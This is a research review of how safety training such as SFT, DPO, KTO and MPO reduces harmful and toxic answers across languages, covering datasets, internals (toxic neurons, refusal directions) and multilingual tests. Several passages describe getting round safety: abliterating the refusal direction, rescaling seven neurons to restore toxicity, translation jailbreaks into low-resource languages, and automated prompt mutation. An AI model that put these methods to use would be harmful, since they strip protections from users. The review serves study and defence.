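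For each toxic prompt, GPT-4o wrote a refusal with the help of a list of harmful Singlish terms, and SEA-Lion's own unsafe answer became the rejected response. For each safe prompt, the researchers kept only SEA-Lion's normal answer. DPO cannot learn from a single answer, so they also tried Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which needs only a label of good or bad for each response. Its loss is

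$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big],\qquad
v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta(x,y)-z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is good}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is bad}\end{cases}$$

Here $r_\theta(x,y)=\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ is the change in the response's log-probability since training began. The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the trained model and the reference model, recomputed for each batch. The weight $\lambda_y$ sets the importance of each example, and equals $\lambda_D$ for good examples and $\lambda_U$ for bad ones.

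Suppose both weights and $\beta$ are 1, $z_0$ is 0.5, and a response's log-probability has risen by 2. If the response is good, its value is $\sigma(1.5)$, or 0.82, and the loss is 0.18. If it is bad, the loss is 0.82. The model can therefore learn from a safe answer without anyone writing a worse one for comparison.

The table shows the results in percent for 12,500 toxic and 12,500 safe Singlish prompts that the researchers had kept out of training.

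| Training | Toxic answers to toxic prompts | Refusals of toxic prompts | Refusals of safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5 | 9.3 | 0.2 |
| SFT | 9.8 | 98.5 | 1.2 |
| DPO | 7.4 | 92.7 | 69.4 |
| KTO | 5.5 | 76.5 | 3.4 |
| SFT then DPO | 8.1 | 99.4 | 24.0 |
| SFT then KTO | 8.7 | 99.6 | 1.0 |
| SFT then KTO, toxic prompts only | 8.4 | 99.3 | 30.6 |

Lim and colleagues' best model, trained with SFT and then KTO, lowered the toxicity rate from 50.5% to 8.7%, a reduction of 83%. They report a 99% reduction in toxicity, and Lemofouet and colleagues repeat that figure in their review. The 99% seems to describe refusals instead, since the share of toxic prompts that the model did not refuse fell from 90.7% to 0.4%.

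The true reduction in toxicity could still be larger than 83%. Only 0.4% of the answers were not refusals, so nearly all the answers the toxicity classifier flagged must have been refusals. Some may have quoted the offensive post, or the classifier may have made mistakes. Someone would have to read the flagged answers to find out.

The last row of the table is the most useful for a developer. When the safe prompts were removed from training, KTO wrongly refused 30.6% of safe prompts, up from 1.0% and worse than DPO's 24.0%. KTO's advantage came from the safe prompts, which its loss allowed it to use, and probably little of it came from the rest of the formula. DPO should benefit in the same way from training pairs in which a helpful answer is preferred to an unnecessary refusal.

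The Singlish training also reduced the toxicity rate on the ToxiGen benchmark from 19.5% to 5.9%. Scores on general ability tests dropped by about 3% on average. Every trained model in the comparison used Singlish data, so the experiment shows that such data works but not how much worse standard English data would have been.

### Borrowing a margin from English

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, looked for a way around poor translations. They reasoned that a model with good English safety training already has a reliable sense of which English responses are safe, and that this could guide training in other languages. To measure it, they used what they call the reward gap. For a pair of responses in language $t$, it is

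$$\mathrm{RG}^t=\frac{1}{|y_w^t|}\log\pi(y_w^t\mid x^t)-\frac{1}{|y_l^t|}\log\pi(y_l^t\mid x^t)$$

where $y_w^t$ is the safe response, $y_l^t$ the unsafe one, and $|y|$ the number of tokens in a response. The gap is large when the model finds the safe response much more probable per token. In Llama 3.1 8B, it averaged 1.58 in English, 0.36 in Chinese and 0.05 in Swahili. The model's harmful-response rates in the same languages were 9%, 22% and 57%.

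MPO trains the model to have the same gap in every language as it has in English. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\beta\,\mathrm{RG}^t_\theta-\mathrm{RG}^d_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)^2\Big]+\mathbb{E}\Big[\big\lVert h^d_\theta-h^d_{\mathrm{ref}}\big\rVert^2\Big]$$

The letter $d$ marks the dominant language, usually English. The first term compares the trained model's gap in language $t$ with the original model's gap for the English version of the same pair. Unlike DPO's loss, which keeps falling as the gap widens, this loss rises again if the gap overshoots its target. The second term penalises any change in $h^d$, the model's internal representation of the English prompt, which protects the model's English while training changes the other languages.

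Zhao and colleagues used only 100 English pairs and their machine translations into six languages. On MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts in several languages, MPO lowered Llama 3.1's failure rate from 31.9% to 6.0%, while DPO on the same data lowered it to 14.7%. The difference was greatest in Swahili, where MPO lowered the rate from 37.8% to 10.8% and DPO lowered it only to 37.1%. General ability changed little, though the tests did not measure over-refusal.

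MPO depends on a strong language to copy. When the researchers used Swahili's gap as the target instead of English's, the average failure rate rose to 44.5%, and with Bengali's it rose to 58.2%. Those gaps are close to zero, so the model learned to assign about equal probability to safe and unsafe responses. For the same reason, MPO probably cannot help with an insult that the model fails to recognise in its English translation. Zhao and colleagues defend copying from English by arguing that safety guidelines are universal, which is reasonable for global harms but leaves out local ones.

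A later test casts doubt on the size of the improvement. Neuwinger and colleagues ran the public MPO model on MultiJail and found that it answered 3.9% of the non-English prompts unsafely, slightly more than the 3.3% for the original Llama 3.1. Zhao and colleagues had counted irrelevant answers as failures, while Neuwinger and colleagues counted only unsafe compliance, so MPO may have mostly replaced confused answers with clear refusals. That would help a Swahili speaker without preventing much harm. The judges must have differed in other ways too, because their results also differed for the original model's English answers, where irrelevant replies should be rare.

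### Translated, localised and harmless versions of a prompt

In October 2026, Neuwinger and colleagues built the largest of these datasets, MSafeTemp, by translating prompts with the harmful phrases removed. For example, if an English prompt asks for a football chant that mocks an ethnic group, a language model replaces the group with a labelled slot and translates the resulting template. It also writes two paraphrases in each language. A second model checks the template before and after translation.

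The first model then fills the slot in three ways. For a translated version, it inserts a general harmful term in the target language. For a localised version, it chooses from a "cultural card", a list of local groups, organisations and events that a language model has compiled for each language. For a harmless version, it might insert the user's losing team. The harmful and harmless prompts have almost the same wording, so a model cannot tell them apart by their general style.

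The researchers turned 2,500 English prompts into more than a million in 44 languages and set aside a fifth of the original prompts, with all their versions, for testing. They also expanded 200 prompts from HarmBench, an English safety benchmark, into 60 languages for testing only. For 11 of the languages, fluent safety experts rated a sample at 4.4 out of 5 for naturalness and 4.5 for cultural fit. The experts agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones. Most of these languages had only one or two raters.

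The table gives results for some released models on the HarmBench prompts, in percent. The first three columns are harmful-response rates, and the last is the over-refusal rate.

| Model | English original | Translated | Localised | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 3.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 31.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
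| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 11.9 | 4.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 7.7 |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5 | 10.1 | 12.2 | 10.2 |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5 | 13.0 | 6.0 | 5.3 |

The models' English results were a poor predictor of their results in other languages. Olmo gave no unsafe answers in English but answered 13.7% of the translated prompts unsafely, while Llama did worst in English. The English figures come from only 200 prompts, so Llama's true rate of unsafe answers in English could plausibly be from 8.5% to 18%.

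Localised prompts usually drew out harmful answers less often than translated ones. Neuwinger and colleagues argue that localised prompts are still valuable because they expose different failures. They tested two models in 12 languages, keeping the wording of each request fixed and changing only whether the filling was local or general. The two kinds of filling worked about equally often, but fewer than half of the requests that succeeded with either kind succeeded with both. Local fillings accounted for about 45% of the failures that only one kind exposed.

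This is weaker evidence about culture than it seems, because local and general fillings would each account for about half of those failures even if they were interchangeable. Changing the filling also matters in itself, since testing only one per template missed roughly half of the templates that some filling could break. Local names clearly add variety, but it is uncertain whether they test cultural knowledge.

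### Fewer harmful answers and more refusals

Neuwinger and colleagues used MSafeTemp to train several open models, first with SFT and then with DPO on the models' own responses. About three quarters of the SFT mix was general instruction data. Of the 58,272 DPO pairs for Apertus-8B, 53,184 taught it to answer harmless prompts instead of refusing them. Pairs with harmful prompts were scarce because the model almost never complied with harmful requests after SFT. A language model labelled all the responses.

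The table shows the results on the multilingual HarmBench prompts, along with scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. All figures are percentages.

| Model and stage | Harmful-response rate | Over-refusal | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B, original | 10.3 | 10.3 | 63.3 |
| after SFT | 3.0 | 13.4 | 50.3 |
| after SFT and DPO | 1.4 | 6.3 | 51.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B, original | 21.5 | 2.7 | 83.0 |
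| after SFT | 4.3 | 28.4 | 75.6 |
| after SFT and DPO | 2.9 | 19.8 | 76.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 15.9 | 4.5 | 84.0 |
| after SFT | 1.7 | 14.1 | 67.9 |
| after SFT and DPO | 2.0 | 5.3 | 68.5 |

Apertus gave fewer harmful answers and refused fewer harmless requests, so reducing harmful answers does not always increase over-refusal. In all three models, SFT increased over-refusal and DPO then reduced it, as one would expect from preference pairs that mostly reward helpful answers.

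Olmo's over-refusal rose much more. After training, the model gave about 19 fewer unsafe answers per 100 harmful prompts but refused about 17 more of every 100 harmless ones. Over-refusal in English hardly changed (10.3% to 10.1%), so almost all the increase was in other languages. The harmless prompts closely resemble harmful ones, so the model should refuse ordinary questions much less often. But if users send more of these harmless look-alikes than harmful requests, the new wrong refusals could easily outnumber the harmful answers that the training prevents. To judge whether that trade-off is acceptable, a developer has to decide how much worse a harmful answer is than an unhelpful one.

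The disputed harmless labels may make over-refusal look worse than it is. In a separate check on Apertus and Llama, most of the extra refusals after SFT were partial or hedged answers. But the choice of test can also hide over-refusal. Llama's over-refusal rate rose by less than one percentage point on the multilingual prompts, but from 4.6% to 24.8% on OR-Bench, an English test of supposedly harmless requests. Neuwinger and colleagues estimate that a model should refuse about 20% of the OR-Bench prompts, which would account for much of the 24.8%.

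Mathematics scores fell by 7 to 16 points. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect that the quality of their general instruction data explains part of the loss. The safety data may not be the main cause. When they trained base models on the safety data alone, without the general instructions, the mathematics score after SFT rose by five points for Olmo, stayed level for Llama and fell by five for Apertus.

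The training helped much less with toxic wording. On a multilingual test of toxic continuations, Olmo's score improved from 7.0% to 5.7%, but Apertus's worsened from 4.7% to 5.8% and Llama's from 4.4% to 6.1%. Learning to refuse harmful requests evidently did not make the models' text less toxic in general, so a developer who wants both would need training data for both.

Harmful-response rates fell almost as much in languages outside the training data as in those in it. The table gives the average rates on translated prompts, in percent.

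| Model | 43 trained languages, before and after | 16 other languages, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.2 → 1.1 | 11.0 → 2.3 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3 → 2.8 | 15.1 → 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 → 2.0 | 16.0 → 2.1 |

Some of the 16 languages were easy cases because they are very close to languages in the training data, as Bosnian is to Croatian and Serbian, and Galician is to Portuguese. Zulu was harder, and Apertus's rate there fell only from 12.4% to 9.7%. Including a language in the training data did not guarantee improvement either. Olmo's rate in Amharic, which was included, rose from 5.8% to 23.1%.

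A language model also graded all these answers. The researchers had two other models regrade 5,000 of them, and the new grades agreed only moderately on which answers were harmful. The regrading did confirm that the final versions of both Apertus and Llama gave harmful answers less often than the original versions.

### What own-language data adds to translation

For widely recognised harms, translated data seems to provide most of the reduction in harmful answers. MSafeTemp began as English prompts, and training on it reduced harmful answers even in most languages it did not include. Krasnodębska and colleagues used prompts that a model generated directly in each language, and their results suggest that a language's own data can still help. After training in six high-resource European languages, their 70-billion-parameter model gave unsafe answers to 5.2% of harmful prompts in six lower-resource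 ones. Adding data in those six lowered the rate to 0.8%, but in their smaller model it raised the rate from 3.9% to 6.0%. The addition also doubled the amount of training data, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of language.

There is better evidence for moderation classifiers, which label text instead of writing it. A review by Lemofouet and colleagues describes CultureGuard, a classifier trained on data that its builders adapted to nine languages and native speakers validated. It outperformed classifiers trained on translated English data when tested in other languages. The review also describes a Hindi project in which 40,000 carefully filtered translations worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. Some of the apparent benefit of native data may therefore come from quality control, which a developer can also apply to translations.

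Native speakers can supply slurs, local references and harmless phrases that translators would never encounter in English sources. It's hard to say how much this improves a trained model, because none of these experiments both compared equal amounts of native and translated preference data and had native speakers judge the results. The closest comparison, between local and global prompts in the Aya data, relied on GPT-4 to judge the results, and GPT-4 missed about half of the harm that native speakers found.

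With a limited budget, a developer should probably translate the common material and save native speakers' time for local harms, harmless prompts that look harmful, and checks on the automatic judge. The harmless prompts need particular attention because removing safe prompts made the Singlish model refuse 30 times as many harmless requests, and the automatic labels in MSafeTemp were least reliable for prompts that only look harmful.

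## What changes inside the model

Researchers can also study the effects of training inside a model by recording the numbers it calculates while processing text, comparing them before and after training, and changing some of them to see how the output changes. Studies of toxic language found that preference training makes insults less likely without removing the model's ability to produce them. Studies of refusal have reached different conclusions about how much of the process different languages share.

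### How a neuron makes a word more likely

A language model represents each token as a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector. After the last layer, the model compares the result with a vector for every token in its vocabulary, and the best matches become the most likely next tokens.

Much of what a layer adds comes from its neurons. Each neuron has a key vector $k_i$, which sets the pattern it detects, and a value vector $v_i$, which it adds to the total when it finds that pattern. Together, a layer's neurons add

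$$\sum_i m_i\,v_i,\qquad m_i=g(k_i\cdot h)$$

Here $h$ is the vector that reaches the neurons. The dot means multiplying two vectors number by number and summing the results, so the sum is large when they point the same way. The function $g$ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks negative ones to nearly zero. Its output $m_i$ is the neuron's activation. Each token $w$ has a vocabulary vector $e_w$. If we ignore later layers, the neuron multiplies the token's probability by $\exp(m_i\,e_w\cdot v_i)$, and the model then rescales all the probabilities to add up to one.

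Suppose a neuron has the key vector $(1, 1)$ and an angry prompt produces $h=(2, 1)$. The dot product is 3, so the activation is also about 3. If $e_w\cdot v_i$ is 0.5 for some slur, the neuron multiplies the slur's probability relative to a word it does not affect by $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5. Suppose training then slightly changes the earlier layers, so that the same prompt produces $h=(1, -0.5)$. The dot product falls to 0.5, the activation to about 0.35, and the multiplier to 1.2. The neuron now promotes the slur much less, although its own weights have not changed.

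### Toxic neurons after DPO

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) found in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* that DPO works much like this in GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 4,096 neurons each. They first trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal vectors to label text as toxic or not. The probe's weights form a vector that points towards toxicity, and the researchers looked for neurons whose value vectors point in nearly the same direction. One of these neurons promoted swearwords, and another promoted words such as "idiots" and "stupid".

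To check that these neurons matter, Lee and colleagues subtracted one neuron's value vector from the model's vectors near the end of its calculations. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke extreme toxicity, this lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, while DPO lowered it from 0.453 to 0.208.

DPO barely changed the weights. For each part of the model, the cosine similarity between the old and new weights was above 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The toxic value vectors were still there, but the prompts activated them less. Many small changes in earlier layers had moved $h$ away from the toxic neurons' key vectors. For one prompt ending in "full of", GPT-2's most likely next word was originally a swearword. DPO made "it" the most likely next word, but the swearword still ranked third.

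The researchers then reversed the effect without retraining by multiplying the key vectors of just seven toxic neurons by ten. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, about where it had started, and the model's fluency did not change. This is strong evidence that DPO had left the ability to produce toxic text in place, at least in this small model.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, accept that the toxic neurons remain but dispute how much of DPO's effect those neurons explain. In four pre-trained models, before any DPO, they set the activations of selected neurons to the neurons' average values after DPO. If DPO worked mainly by lowering the activations of toxic neurons, changing only those neurons should reproduce most of its effect. The table gives the toxicity scores, which come from a different classifier than the one Lee and colleagues used.

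| Model | Before DPO | Only the 256 most toxic neurons changed | Every neuron whose change lowered toxicity | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.210 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.245 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.191 |

The 256 most toxic neurons account for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium, but only about 3% in Llama and Gemma. The rest comes from tiny changes in very many neurons. Some of these neurons point towards toxicity and became less active, while others point away from it and became more active.

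Yang and colleagues show that these neurons together roughly match or exceed DPO's effect. This explains less than it seems to, because the group contains more than half of all the neurons and the researchers chose them because they changed in the right direction. A better test is their attempt to imitate DPO without using its results. They changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1%, lowering those that write towards toxicity and raising those that write away from it. This matched DPO's effect in Llama and exceeded it in the other three models, although the models became slightly worse at continuing Wikipedia sentences.

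The idea that DPO works mainly through a few toxic neurons is therefore wrong, especially for larger models. The finding that it leaves the toxic directions in the weights still holds, since the value vectors in all four models barely changed during training (cosine similarity of 0.99). Yang and colleagues infer that a small disturbance almost anywhere in a model could bring toxic output back. They did not test this, so the only direct evidence that toxicity can be switched back on comes from GPT-2 medium.

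The training data is another reason for caution. Lee and colleagues produced the toxic half of each preference pair by steering GPT-2 with the same probe they later used to find toxic neurons. DPO therefore trained the model to reject text that the probe had helped to create, which makes the model's shift away from the probe's direction less surprising. Yang and colleagues used pairs made in the same way. Pairs labelled by people for insults or condescension might change a model differently.

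### The same neurons in several languages

Li and colleagues also trained on those pairs, and investigated why English training had made text less toxic in 17 languages. They studied mGPT, which has 196,608 neurons. They used a probe trained on English comments to find the 100 neurons whose value vectors pointed most strongly towards toxicity. Of these, 36 were active on average while the model continued English prompts.

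Many of the 36 neurons promote related words in several languages. One promotes "sex" along with its equivalents in Malay, Spanish and Russian. Toxic prompts in many of the 17 languages activated the same 36 neurons, which shows that their key vectors are multilingual too. After DPO on English pairs, the neurons' average activation fell in every language. If a neuron activates on abuse in both English and Spanish and promotes swearwords in both, training that reduces its activation in English should also reduce it in Spanish.

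The researchers also changed the activations directly. When they raised the activations of four neurons linked to sexual content, harmless continuations of "I want to" became obscene in English, Chinese, French and Spanish. When they lowered the activations of all 36 neurons, average toxicity across the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032.

Li and colleagues showed that changing the activations of a few neurons can control toxicity in many languages, but not that DPO reduces toxicity through those neurons. They chose how much to change the activations, whereas Yang and colleagues set them to the values that DPO had produced and found a much smaller effect. Nobody has shown how mGPT would do on that stricter test. English training might carry over to other languages mainly through small changes spread across many shared neurons, which would explain the result but make the mechanism harder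 to trace.

The label "toxic" is also imprecise. Li and colleagues could not name a toxic theme for at least 15 of the 36 neurons, and one of the others mainly promotes ordinary words for women and girls in several languages. Suppressing that neuron could make a model less likely to mention women at all, a side effect that toxicity scores would not show.

### Predicting where English training will carry over

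A neuron's activation depends on $k_i\cdot h$, so a shared neuron helps only if a prompt produces a similar $h$ in both languages. In the earlier example, the English prompt gave $(2, 1)$. If its Spanish translation gives $(1.9, 1.1)$, the neuron is just as active, and a change that lowers its activation for English will probably do the same for Spanish. If the Hindi translation gives $(0.2, 0.1)$, the neuron was barely active even before training. Any toxic words in the Hindi continuation must come from other neurons, which English training may not have changed.

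Li and colleagues measured this similarity with bilingual sentence retrieval. They took 200 toxic prompts available in every test language and checked how often the internal vector for a translated prompt was closer to its English original than to any other English prompt. They averaged the results across all layers of mGPT. Languages with higher retrieval accuracy also had larger percentage drops in expected maximum toxicity after English DPO, with a correlation of 0.73. For two sizes of BLOOM and for Llama 2, the correlation ranged from 0.59 to 0.78.

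A correlation of 0.73 means that retrieval accuracy accounts for about half of the variation between languages. It is useful as an easy first check because it requires only a few hundred translated sentences and no toxicity classifier for the new language. It would predict weak carry-over to languages that a model represents very differently from English, either because they are only distantly related to English or because the model saw little of them in pre-training. But all 17 languages in the experiment had at least moderate resources, so using it for Igbo or Kamba would be extrapolation. Because it is measured on translated prompts, it is also a poor guide to insults that have no English counterpart.

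### A refusal direction that works across languages

Research on refusal has looked for a direction in the model's internal vectors instead of individual neurons. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) introduced the method for chat models. Researchers average the vectors for harmful prompts, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract:

$$q=\bar h_{\text{harmful}}-\bar h_{\text{harmless}},\qquad h'=h-(h\cdot\hat q)\,\hat q$$

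The vector $\hat q$ is $q$ rescaled to length one, and $h'$ is $h$ with its component along $\hat q$ removed. For example, if $\hat q$ is $(1, 0)$ and $h$ is $(3, 2)$, then $h'$ is $(0, 2)$. Removing this component throughout a model largely stops it from refusing, while adding $q$ makes it refuse harmless requests. The removal is called abliteration, and Krasnodębska and colleagues started from models that had undergone it.

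Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested whether the refusal direction is the same in 14 languages. They machine-translated English prompts and studied models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families. When they removed the direction calculated from English prompts, every model complied with many more harmful requests in all the languages. Removing directions calculated from German, Chinese or Thai prompts typically raised compliance to around 90% or more in the other languages.

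Yoruba was a partial exception, because the English direction affected it less reliably than the other languages. Gemma 2 9B already complied with 57% of harmful requests in Yoruba, and removing the English direction raised this to 87%. Adding the direction cut compliance to zero in most languages but only to 28% in Yoruba.

Models refuse less often outside English, which is puzzling if languages share a refusal direction. Wang and colleagues suggest that models separate harmful prompts from harmless ones less clearly in other languages, which weakens the refusal signal. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that models complied with, alongside a standard measure of how clearly the two groups of prompts separate (higher is clearer).

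| Language | Llama 3.1 8B: compliance | Llama: separation | Gemma 2 9B: compliance | Gemma: separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9 | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.31 |
| German | 3.5 | 0.22 | 1.4 | 0.29 |
| Chinese | 11.9 | 0.23 | 3.1 | 0.28 |
| Thai | 10.0 | 0.24 | 4.5 | 0.28 |
| Yoruba | 82.9 | 0.32 | 56.6 | 0.23 |

Gemma fits the explanation well, since its compliance rises as separation falls. Llama doesn't fit, because it separates the two groups better in Yoruba than in German but complies far more often in Yoruba. Weak separation may be part of the problem, but this measure can't predict which languages are unsafe.

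Refusal may involve more than one mechanism, even if a single direction can control it. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of incomplete questions and of tasks the model cannot do. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for these refusals were clearly different, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. But adding any of them had nearly the same effect. The model refused both harmful and harmless prompts more often, and the choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal.

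Their study examined kinds of refusal, not languages, but it weakens the argument for universality. A refusal direction found in German could stop refusals in Korean even if the model produces refusals somewhat differently in the two languages. The study also suggests that simply adding a refusal direction is a poor way to fix weak safety in a language, because over-refusal would rise too.

### Weak links in four African languages

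In August 2026, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, challenged the idea of universal safety representations with evidence from Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful English questions and wrote a second, culturally localised version of each. The researchers then calculated the difference between harmful and harmless prompts in each language and measured how much of the English difference it contained:

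$$\text{retained component}=100\times\frac{q_{\text{English}}\cdot q_{\text{other}}}{q_{\text{English}}\cdot q_{\text{English}}}$$

If the English difference is $(4, 0)$ and the Hausa difference is $(0.2, 3)$, the retained component is $0.2/4$, or 5%. The model still distinguishes the two kinds of Hausa prompt, but almost entirely along a direction perpendicular to the English one.

For the literal translations, the retained component was below 10% in 11 of 12 combinations of language and model, and in several it was negative. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. Localising the prompts made little difference, so cultural references do not seem to be the main cause.

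These results conflict less with those of Wang and colleagues than the two titles suggest. The earlier claim covered only languages in which models already refuse reliably, and Yoruba, the one African language in that study, fitted it worst. The methods also differ. Wang and colleagues searched for the layer and token position where removing the direction had the greatest effect, which in Llama was around layer 12. Oppong and colleagues reported their main figures for layer 16 and did not change any activations, so they found a correlation but did not test what causes refusal. They also had no comparison language, such as German, to show how large the retained component is on their measure when models refuse reliably.

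Poor language ability may explain some failures. Qwen 2.5 sometimes answered Twi prompts in French or Yoruba, and several models produced broken Amharic script. But it cannot explain every failure, because Mistral evidently understood one harmful Swahili request and answered it in fluent, grammatical Swahili instead of refusing.

### Recognising harm and writing a refusal

Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, suggest that such cases may occur because a model can detect harm in every language, but detection leads to refusal less reliably in some. They tested Sarvam-30B, an open model built for English and Indian languages, with prompts in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. At layer 11 of 19, the direction separating harmful from harmless prompts was nearly the same in all six languages, with a cosine similarity of about 0.90 between English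 and the Indian languages.

The change that accompanied an actual refusal came later, was almost perpendicular to this harm direction, and depended more on language. In Sarvam, a mixture-of-experts model, most layers contain many separate groups of neurons, called experts, and use only a few for each token. At layer 11, English shared five to seven of the ten experts most associated with harmful prompts with each Indian language. By the last layer, it shared at most two.

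To test whether recognising harm leads to refusal, Kompella and Mahajan added the harm direction at layer 10 while Sarvam wrote its answer. Sarvam then refused 65% of the harmful requests in Indian languages that it had previously answered, but only 4% of the harmless ones. Halving the output of one part of the last layer that worked against refusal made it refuse 54% of those harmful requests, with little loss of fluency. Sarvam could therefore refuse in these languages without further training, much as Llama 3 could refuse in Swahili.

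The account is promising, but it is based mainly on one model, Sarvam, and 100 pairs of prompts. The drop in shared experts also appeared in a second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. Sarvam reasons mostly in English before it answers, even when the user writes in an Indian language, so models that answer directly may work differently.

In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) mapped safety pathways in English and nine other languages, including Bengali, Swahili, Korean and Nepali. They defined a safety pathway as a pair of neurons in neighbouring layers that tend to be active together on harmful requests, or in which changing the first neuron affects the second. They found that each of the other nine languages shared a small set of these pathways with English.

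When the researchers set the shared neurons to their usual activations for harmless text, harmful-response rates in the other languages rose sharply. On one set of translated prompts, the rate rose from 31% to 53% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 33% to 92% in Qwen3-8B. Changing the same number of random pathways had almost no effect. This is better evidence of a shared mechanism than a similarity score, because the researchers intervened and saw refusals become less common. Oddly, disabling all of Qwen's safety pathways raised the rate only to 83%, less than disabling the shared ones alone. The effects of switching off neurons may not be additive.

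The researchers also fine-tuned only the weights linked to English safety pathways, less than 1% of each model, on safe answers in English and other languages. In each of five tests on Gemma 2, they left one language out of the training data. The average harmful-response rate in the omitted languages fell from 10.1% to 3.9% on MultiJail. Whether the choice of weights matters seems to depend on the model. In Qwen, training random pathways lowered the MultiJail rate only from 28% to 27%, while training the safety pathways lowered it to 8%. In Llama, training random pathways lowered it from 32% to 9%, and training the safety pathways lowered it to 5%.

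How well a model handles a language could explain much of the disagreement between these studies. Sarvam's developers built it for Indian languages, and its harm direction is almost the same in all of them. The models that Oppong and colleagues examined are mostly much weaker in Twi and Amharic, which show almost no link to English. Swahili is a mixed case, with a moderate link to English in Llama and none in Mistral or Qwen 2.5. Developers therefore have to check each combination of model and language.

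### Suppressed but not erased

Both lines of research suggest that safety training suppresses offensive output without erasing the ability to produce it. DPO leaves the toxic value vectors almost unchanged, and removing a single direction makes a model that has learned to refuse comply again, without any new examples of harmful answers. Lee et al. and Yang et al. both suspect that the KL penalty is partly responsible, since it discourages large changes to the model. Later fine-tuning can also weaken the suppression, sometimes with as few as 100 examples.

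A model may therefore still be able to produce an insult it learned in pre-training when it is using a language where the suppression is weak. A low toxicity score in English is no evidence that the model has lost this ability, or that a Hindi prompt will not bypass the suppression.

These methods cannot show that a model is free of a particular kind of offence. A probe trained on English comments finds directions associated with English abuse, and could miss a neuron that promotes a Tamil caste insult. The experiments on toxicity used DPO on machine-generated pairs, so they are weak evidence about what reinforcement learning from human judgements changes inside a model. The work also requires access to a model's weights, so outsiders cannot repeat it on the closed models that many people use.

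## Tests and incidents in released models

Chatbot developers usually add a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model reads before every conversation, and may add filters that block some requests or answers. Tests of released models often measure the combined effect of the trained model, the system prompt and any filters, so outsiders can seldom tell how much of a good result comes from preference training. These tests are still the most direct evidence of how released models respond to people who write in different languages.

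### A gap that has narrowed

*PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024) tested more than 60 models by having them continue 425,000 openings from web text in 17 languages. The continuations were more toxic in languages with less available data. Models with preference training were less toxic than those without it, but the method of preference training made no significant difference. Like other tests that rely on Perspective API, it left out the languages in which models are weakest.

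Early tests of harmful requests found large gaps between low-resource and high-resource languages. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful English requests and sent them to GPT-4. Lemofouet and colleagues report in their review that translation into low-resource languages succeeded 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% for high-resource languages. The 79% counts a request as successful if it worked in any one of several low-resource languages, so the rate for each language was lower. The developers of MultiJail, whose prompts several of the training experiments used, found a smaller but still serious difference. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), harmful content in that study was about three times as likely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, even when users weren't trying to attack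 the model.

The gap has since almost disappeared in the leading models, at least on the same prompts. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated the MultiJail test on 13 models released in 2025 and 2026 and collected 81,900 answers. For all the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the rate of unsafe answers in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese was within about one percentage point of the rate in English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese.

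This is good evidence of progress, but MultiJail has been public since 2023, so developers have had time to train on similar prompts. Its low-resource languages also have tens or hundreds of millions of speakers, so the result may not hold for smaller languages such as Twi or Kamba.

Smaller open models still show a safety gap between English and other languages. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a test of Llama 3.1 8B on harmful prompts in English and in machine translation, with a small classifier labeling the answers. The classifier found no unsafe answers in English but some in every other language tested. The highest rate, 24% for one set of Yoruba prompts, is six answers out of 25, and no Yoruba speaker checked them. Even if all six labels are right, the sample is so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 43%.

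Most of these tests send a fixed list of questions, but a determined user can keep changing the wording until something works. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a Polish study that used a small, cheap model to alter prompts, and the changes also worked against other models. The success rates were significantly higher than in English. A model can therefore handle plain requests equally well in two languages but be easier to manipulate in one of them.

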